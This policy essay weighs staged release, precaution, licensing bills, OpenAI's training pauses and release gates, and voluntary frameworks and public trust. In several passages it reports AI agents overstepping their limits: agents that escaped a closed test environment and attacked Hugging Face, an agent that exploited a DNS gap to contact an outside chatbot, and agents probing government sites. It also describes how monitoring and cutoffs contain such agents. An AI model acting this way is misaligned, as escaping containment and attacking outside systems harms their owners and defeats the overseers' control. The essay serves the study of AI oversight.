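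Singapore's government is running trials to learn how to introduce AI agents responsibly, and is strengthening its frameworks to cover more autonomous systems, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). Because the government both deploys the agents in these trials and writes the frameworks, its agencies' mistakes could improve its advice to everyone else. This would work best if it published its failures as well as its successes.

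### What a staged release can catch

In an invented example, a chatbot has a fault that harms one user in 5,000. Its vendor releases it to 1,000 people, then another 10,000, then another 100,000. The chance that the fault harms at least one of n users is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ.

| Stage | New users | Expected victims | Chance that the fault harms anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
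| Second | 10,000 | 2 | 86% |
| Third | 100,000 | 20 | Almost 100% |

If the vendor stops after any stage in which somebody is harmed, the expected total is about 4 victims, compared with about 22 if it releases the chatbot to all 111,000 people at once. Staged release therefore prevents most of the expected harm, although there is still an 11% chance that nobody is harmed in the first two stages and the fault reaches the third.

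The calculation assumes that the vendor learns of every injury. If it learned of only one in ten, the expected number of victims would rise to about 18, and releasing in stages would achieve very little. Four conditions have to hold for a staged release to work well.

Building safeguards step by step works only if harm appears promptly. A patient who takes ibuprofen with warfarin may bleed within days, but a teenager may take years to become dependent on a companion chatbot, and the vendor could finish all three stages before then. The harm also has to be visible. Someone who gets poor financial advice may never find out it was poor.

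Next, the vendor must be able to trace the harm to the chatbot. A hospital doctor who treats a bleed may not ask where the patient got her advice, and even if he does, he may not tell the vendor. Finally, the vendor must be able to reverse the release, and the harm must not be so grave that even one case is unacceptable.

The early users also need to resemble the later ones. A clinic that tried its chatbot only on its own staff might have no warfarin patients in the trial. Since the first users take risks mostly for other people's benefit, the clinic should tell them they are in a trial and arrange compensation in advance.

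### Irreversible harm, fast progress and habit

Some harms fail these conditions so badly that gradual adoption is the wrong method. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the first visible sign of failure could be the disaster itself. A developer can instead try to take its early steps in a closed environment, where mistakes should hurt nobody. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from such an environment, so these trials can also need strong safeguards.

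AI may also improve faster than safeguards can be built step by step. In early August 2026, OpenAI saw signs that its unreleased model Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of cybersecurity risk on its own scale. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September. Less than six weeks passed between the early August signs and the launch, about a quarter of the time the FCA allows for one group of live tests.

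Singapore's experience with independent testing shows how long incremental rule-making can take. IMDA and Aicadium proposed such testing in June 2023, and the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first testing firms in October 2026, 40 months later. Some of that time was useful, because the pilot with 17 deployers showed that ready-made benchmarks were of limited use for testing applications. Nobody could have written that finding into accreditation criteria with much confidence in 2023.

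However, the main experiment, the pilot, did not begin until February 2025, halfway through the 40 months. The FCA moved faster. It proposed live testing in April 2025 (FCA, *FS25/5*, 2025) and had selected its first firms by September. The comparison is not entirely fair, because supervising a few volunteers is easier than vouching for a new profession. Still, the 20-month delay before the first trial was due more to priorities than to any need to learn slowly.

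Another objection, based on Collingridge's dilemma, is that temporary arrangements become permanent. Companies build their procedures around voluntary guidelines and then resist stricter rules that would make them start again. Customers also come to depend on products. A rule that would have affected five clinics in a product's first year might affect 500 in its fifth, and many would ask the government not to apply it.

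A government can reduce this danger by announcing in advance what would make it take the next step. Chng says that Google, Meta, Singapore Airlines and others have committed to publishing chatbot info cards within 12 months. IMDA could announce now that it will seek a binding rule if, say, a third of them have not published a useful card by the end of July 2027. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether a government is learning gradually or has decided not to regulate.

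### Precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, covers cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

The best argument for precaution is that a government can correct the mistake of delaying a safe product, but not the mistake of allowing one that causes an irreversible disaster. People lose the benefits of a delayed product only until the government allows it. Precaution also answers part of Singapore's case for waiting, because a government can forbid a dangerous use before it can measure the danger precisely.

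The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong versions of the principle rule out every option, since doing nothing is risky too. For example, a clinic that rejects a chatbot may leave patients with nobody to ask at night. His objection is persuasive for ordinary products, where acting and waiting risk harms of similar size, but much less so when acting could cause permanent harm and waiting would cause a delay.

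### Prior approval and the American bills

Prior approval, or licensing, requires a developer to satisfy a regulator before releasing a product. Three bills in the US Congress move towards this, to different degrees. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

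| Bill | Main sponsor | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a developer can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representative Don Beyer, with two colleagues | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |

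The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The proposals became much stronger within a few months, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, so they fit Lindblom's theory poorly.

The best argument for licensing is that it makes developers prove their systems are safe while there is still time to act if they cannot. It also protects careful companies. A developer that spends three more months on safety loses customers if its rivals do not, but a licensing law makes them all pass the same test.

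The weaknesses of licensing depend on its design. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but a licence for public release alone would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. The attack happened during an internal test, and the company did not plan to release the main model involved. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would have had a better chance of noticing the risk.

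A licence is also only as good as the tests behind it, so Singapore's point about tools and staff applies here too. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Singapore needed 40 months to accredit five testing firms for less demanding work, so some developers may struggle to find competent and independent auditors by then. Even prior approval therefore has to be introduced somewhat gradually. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would take 18 months to start.

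### OpenAI's pauses and release gates

A pause stops development until safeguards catch up. OpenAI announced one on 18 August 2026, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its newest models intended for release. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that the stop lasted two weeks and that the largest planned training run remained on hold afterwards. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

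The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused because an agent, during a training task that involved searching, had exploited a gap in its environment's DNS, the system that matches website names to numerical addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The company stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future.

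The best argument for pauses is that a company can stop a training run on the day it finds a problem, long before a legislature could meet. The company also does not need to know in advance what the problem will be.

The drawback is that the company alone decides when to stop, when to restart and what counts as fixed. 刘 notes that outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI completed the safety work. Some commenters suspected that a "safety pause" could become an excuse for a disappointing training run.

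A company that pauses alone may also fall behind. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. In September he discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival companies, which Siddiqui thought might be hard to agree on. President Trump told reporters that month that the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China.

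In November OpenAI published a more regular system in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model passes through three stages, and the company reviews the safety of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next:

1. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model without live internet access. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model's behaviour.
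2. In internal use, employees work with the model, which can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI first tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions.
3. In external use, the public gets access. Outside testers examine the most capable models beforehand, and OpenAI investigates suspicious use afterwards.

This is a form of staged release that starts much earlier than the one in the 2023 paper. It improves on improvised pauses because the company has to meet a requirement before it goes ahead. OpenAI can also now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But a faster cutoff does not shorten the time people take to decide to use it, which may have been part of the delay on 20 September.

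The weak point of building safeguards step by step is that the company itself decides whether a model moves to the next stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common element of companies' policies, but the companies write those conditions themselves. For models at the "Critical" level, an outside regulator should decide whether they can proceed, both before internal use and before release. This would combine OpenAI's stages with the licensing in the American bills, and less capable models could still go through the stages without a licence.

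### The aviation comparison

AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) reports a September 2026 post in which Teo, Singapore's digital minister, compared AI with civil aviation. She wrote that travellers expect to arrive safely because of "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations", and that aviation would never have grown without that assurance. She thinks AI will need similar arrangements "in time to come". Until then, Singapore will build safeguards alongside adoption, because the safeguards need more research and testing.

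Supporters of gradual rules can point out that nobody wrote aviation's safety standards at the start. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the US did not pass a law to license pilots and certify aircraft until 1926. Investigators have studied crashes ever since, and regulators have changed the rules in response.

Supporters of prior approval can use the same history. An airline today cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, and it would not be allowed to test a new wing on 1,000 passengers first. Supporters can also point out that the 1926 law came before mass air travel, and that American manufacturers wanted it because the public did not trust flying. Chatbots, by contrast, reached hundreds of millions of people before most governments had any rules for them.

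Aviation is also unusually well suited to learning from experience. A crash is immediate and obvious, flight recorders help investigators find the cause, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. Many harms from chatbots are slow or hidden, and nobody can withdraw every copy of an open-weight model after its release.

Even so, prior approval has failed in aviation. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model only after the second crash. A licensing regime for AI would have the same weakness if the regulator relied on developers to test their own models.

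OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would be similar to aviation's safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a risk is acceptable. The paper also acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Past experience is a better guide to a new airliner, which behaves much like the last one, than to a new model, which may be able to do things its predecessor could not.

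Teo's plan to build safeguards alongside adoption is reasonable for the clinic's chatbot if the clinic can notice mistakes and switch the chatbot off. The plan is much harder to defend for a model like Astra, which can break into well-protected systems without guidance. Regulators should approve such a model before anyone depends on it, as they would a new airliner.

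## Whether frameworks change conduct and earn trust

Waiting for binding rules makes sense only if voluntary frameworks do some good in the meantime. Whether they do depends on a series of steps: the frameworks change what companies do, the changes make AI safer, people notice and trust it more, and that trust brings in users. Any step can fail. A company might sign a code and carry on as before, or make its chatbot much safer without customers knowing.

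### Promises and public proof

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included red-teaming models, protecting model weights and developing watermarks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divides them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole research team settled the rest.

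The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and none earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI.

A company could keep its promise and still score zero, because the researchers counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. For example, a company could guard its model weights well without publishing how. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. All 16 got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to the same government consortium.

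The study therefore measures what companies disclose, not whether they kept their promises. Even perfect compliance would not show that the commitments changed anything, because a company may promise what it already does. For example, every company reported what its models could do, which is also good marketing. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better.

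Under the G7's Hiroshima process, companies describe their own conduct. The OECD (2025) analysed 20 submissions in *How are AI developers managing risks?* and announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, for which they read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages but rarely included figures such as error rates. Most did not clearly separate what a company was doing from what it planned to do.

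Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report gave companies a structure for assigning responsibilities and finding gaps in their policies, which is modest evidence that reporting can affect conduct. However, fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the reporting framework submitted a report.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using public material and a company survey, with a cut-off of 3 June. Anthropic got a C+ overall, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. The companies did best at sharing information, where the top grade was B+. On existential safety, which includes their plans for controlling very advanced AI, six got an F and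 none got more than a D+.

These grades depend on the experts' judgement, and the institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so the documented facts behind the grades deserve more weight than the letters. One such fact is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. OpenAI nevertheless paused some of its training twice in the following four months. Companies may therefore do more or less than they pledge in writing.

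The index also provides some evidence that law affects companies' conduct. Five companies published or expanded their safety frameworks as compliance deadlines in the EU and the US approached. The timing suggests that the deadlines improved at least the documentation, though the Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds and truly independent audits. Mistral came last despite being based in the EU, which has the strictest AI law of the three regions. This is weak evidence that the law is ineffective, because the European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until two months after the index's cut-off.

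### Do companies that sign up cause less harm?

More organisations are adopting policies on responsible AI, but not fast enough to keep pace with deployment, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Policy counts also do not measure injuries. In 2025 Wang and colleagues wrote that there was little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory approaches worked better, because most policies were so new. Singapore's pilot of outside testing cannot provide that evidence, because it did not compare tested applications with untested ones.

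A simple comparison of companies that adopt a framework with companies that do not could give a badly wrong estimate of the framework's effect. Suppose that, of 100 chatbot vendors, 50 are careful and have two harmful incidents a year each, and 50 are careless and have ten each. A voluntary framework attracts 40 of the careful vendors and 10 of the careless ones, and has no effect on any of them.

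| | Careful vendors | Careless vendors | Incidents a year | Average per vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the framework | 40 | 10 | 180 | 3.6 |
| Did not adopt it | 10 | 40 | 420 | 8.4 |

Vendors with the framework would have fewer than half as many incidents as the others, even though the framework had no effect. Reporting could distort the comparison in the opposite direction. If the framework led its members to look for incidents and disclose them, those vendors might appear more dangerous than vendors that never checked.

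Careless companies sometimes join voluntary schemes too. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which certified sites without checking them very thoroughly, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. A seal is most useful to a business that customers would otherwise avoid, so an easy test can attract untrustworthy applicants. IMDA's chatbot info card could have this problem, because almost any deployer can meet its minimum requirements.

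The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. American manufacturers launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, but their trade association at first had no outside checks or effective penalties for members that ignored it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly. Companies may have used membership to avoid scrutiny, although those that joined may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

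Random selection avoids this difficulty. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared these workplaces with similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces. The inspectors could impose fines, so the result supports checks with consequences, not voluntary codes.

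Singapore could run a similar experiment with AI testing. If 60 deployers applied for free tests, IMDA could pick 30 at random to go first and have the rest wait six months. A separate team, not told which chatbots had been tested, could then put the same questions to all 60. Nobody would lose much by waiting, and IMDA would learn whether the testing makes chatbots safer. It would need a larger trial to detect a small effect or a rare harm.

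### What surveys and experiments say about trust

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They report in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* that 66% used AI regularly and 54% were wary of trusting it. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the work. It sells advice on AI, so it benefits if companies worry about trust, but the university team ran the study independently.

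According to *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, a summary of the same survey, 39% of people in advanced economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 57% in emerging ones. People everywhere had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety. About 70% thought regulation was necessary, while 43% thought their country's existing laws were sufficient.

Singapore was one of five advanced economies with comparatively high trust and use, which fits IMDA's belief that good governance encourages both. But the other four were Israel, Latvia, Norway and Switzerland, which do not share Singapore's frameworks. A survey at one point in time cannot separate the effect of a framework from the effects of wealth, education or experience with technology.

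Americans' doubts about AI extend beyond the technology to the government and companies responsible for it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 39% trusted neither main party to handle it. These questions were about pace and politics, so the answers don't measure trust in any particular chatbot. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

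A framework written by a government and carried out by companies may not reassure people who doubt both. The UK government says in its roadmap for outside assurance that the public cares as much about who checks an AI product as about how they check it. If that is right, a hospital pharmacist's name on a clinic's information card might increase patients' trust more than a certificate from an unfamiliar firm.

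Experiments can test the effect of a label more directly than polls can. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues asked 302 people about imagined AI systems with and without a certification label. The label increased trust and willingness to use the AI, especially when the stakes were high. This is good evidence that people respond to labels, but participants could not know whether the certified systems were any better, so a dishonest vendor with a convincing logo might get the same response.

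Labels can also lower trust in content that deserves it. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the US and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people think it was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false. The label did not make them better at identifying false headlines.

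A warning inside the answer itself did better in an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people were less confident in it, agreed with it less often, and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some of its mistakes. This result is a problem for any framework that counts rising trust as success, because people did better when they trusted the AI less.

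### Use without trust

IMDA expects trust to bring in users, though it observes that many people already use generative AI with reservations. The UK government is also counting on confidence. It expects the country's AI assurance industry to grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adoption come down.

Recent American figures fit IMDA's observation better than its theory. Between April and November 2025, the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%, and the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that use was rising while opinions of AI worsened and trust stayed low. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though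 a change in the question makes the exact increase uncertain.

Age differences suggest the same thing. Adults under 50 were twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, but those under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Gillespie and colleagues, however, found that younger people both use AI more and trust it more. Both results can be right because the surveys asked about different things. A student may trust a chatbot to summarise a chapter and still fear that AI will leave her without a job.

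The Melbourne survey is the best evidence in these studies that trust and use go together. In emerging economies, where trust was higher, 80% of people used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. But use could also produce trust, as people who find a chatbot helpful grow less wary. Another factor could also explain both, such as the larger benefits that people in emerging economies may expect from AI.

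People also use AI for reasons that have little to do with trust. About 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which search engines often show without being asked. Half of employees feel they will be left behind if they do not use AI, according to Gillespie and colleagues.

Trust probably matters more where people have a real choice and a mistake would be serious. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information and 20% used them for medical advice. This fits the idea that people are choosier about riskier tasks, although they also need medical advice less often. A hospital choosing between two vendors has more time and expertise to compare evidence than a patient does, so vendors may well win hospital customers by offering better safeguards.

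For everyday chatbots, the weak link between trust and use undermines the frameworks' reasoning that safeguards attract customers by earning trust. If people use a chatbot whether or not they trust it, a company loses little business by skipping a safeguard, and IMDA cannot count on the market to reward companies that pay for one. Governments would then have to justify safeguards by the harm they prevent and, in some cases, make them compulsory.

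### When more trust does harm

Many people already rely on AI too much. In the Melbourne survey, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. A campaign to increase their trust in AI could easily make this worse.

For example, each error that patients fail to notice in the invented medical tool from the discussion of risk costs $50,000. Suppose the vendor adopts a framework, improves the tool and puts a certificate on its website. Errors fall by a quarter, but patients who see the certificate check the answers less carefully.

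| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a year | 100 | 75 |
| Share that nobody notices | 20% | 40% |
| Unnoticed errors a year | 20 | 30 |
| Expected loss a year | $1 million | $1.5 million |

The tool itself is safer than before, but ten more patients come to harm each year because they trust it more and are less cautious. The vendor would have had to halve the number of errors just to offset this. Real patients might react less strongly to a certificate, but the vendor would not find that out by asking them how much they trusted the tool.

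A better measure would be how often patients follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. If they followed 90% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones, they would hardly be telling the two apart. A warning that reduced those figures to 85% and 40% would lower their overall trust but protect many of them from bad advice. IMDA already says it wants users to adjust how much they rely on a chatbot's answers, and this measure would let it check whether info cards help them do that.

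### Do voluntary frameworks delay the law?

Critics say voluntary frameworks delay binding law by letting companies and politicians claim that somebody is already dealing with the problem. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

American online privacy is a well-documented case. In July 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, advised Congress against a privacy law because companies were making progress by regulating themselves, partly through seals such as TRUSTe's. The FTC then surveyed commercial websites and found that, of the randomly chosen sites that collected personal data, only 20% at least partly followed all four of its basic principles: tell people about the collection, give them a choice, let them see their data and keep it secure.

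In 1999 the FTC gave self-regulation as its reason for not yet seeking a privacy law. It asked Congress for one in May 2000, but by late 2001 a new chairman had dropped the request, and two decades later Congress still had not passed a general privacy law. The link between self-regulation and the delay is clearer here than in most such cases, though Congress might have rejected a law in 1999 even if the FTC had asked for one.

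The evidence that voluntary commitments delay regulation is weaker for AI. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI, and Axios reports that the companies' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement. Critics would expect this, but it does not prove that the commitments caused the delay, because Congress is also slow to regulate many technologies that have no voluntary code.

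Defenders reply that voluntary frameworks work out the terms and tests that legislators later use, as happened with California's SB 53. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that called for stronger safeguards as its models' abilities became more dangerous, and other developers wrote similar policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily committed to publishing such frameworks. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

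SB 53 also keeps a weakness of the voluntary version by letting each developer set its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to weaken the framework. California can therefore punish a company for breaking its commitments but has little power to make it adopt strong enough ones.

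Both sides can learn from the FTC, which did much of what a careful supporter of voluntary rules would recommend. It set out four clear principles, measured whether companies followed them and admitted that most did not. It still had to persuade Congress to act, and Congress did not act while it had the chance. Congress could instead have passed a law in 1999 that would take effect in 2001 unless 80% of sites were following the principles by then. Legislators could still have postponed it, as the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI, but companies would have had to ask for the delay.
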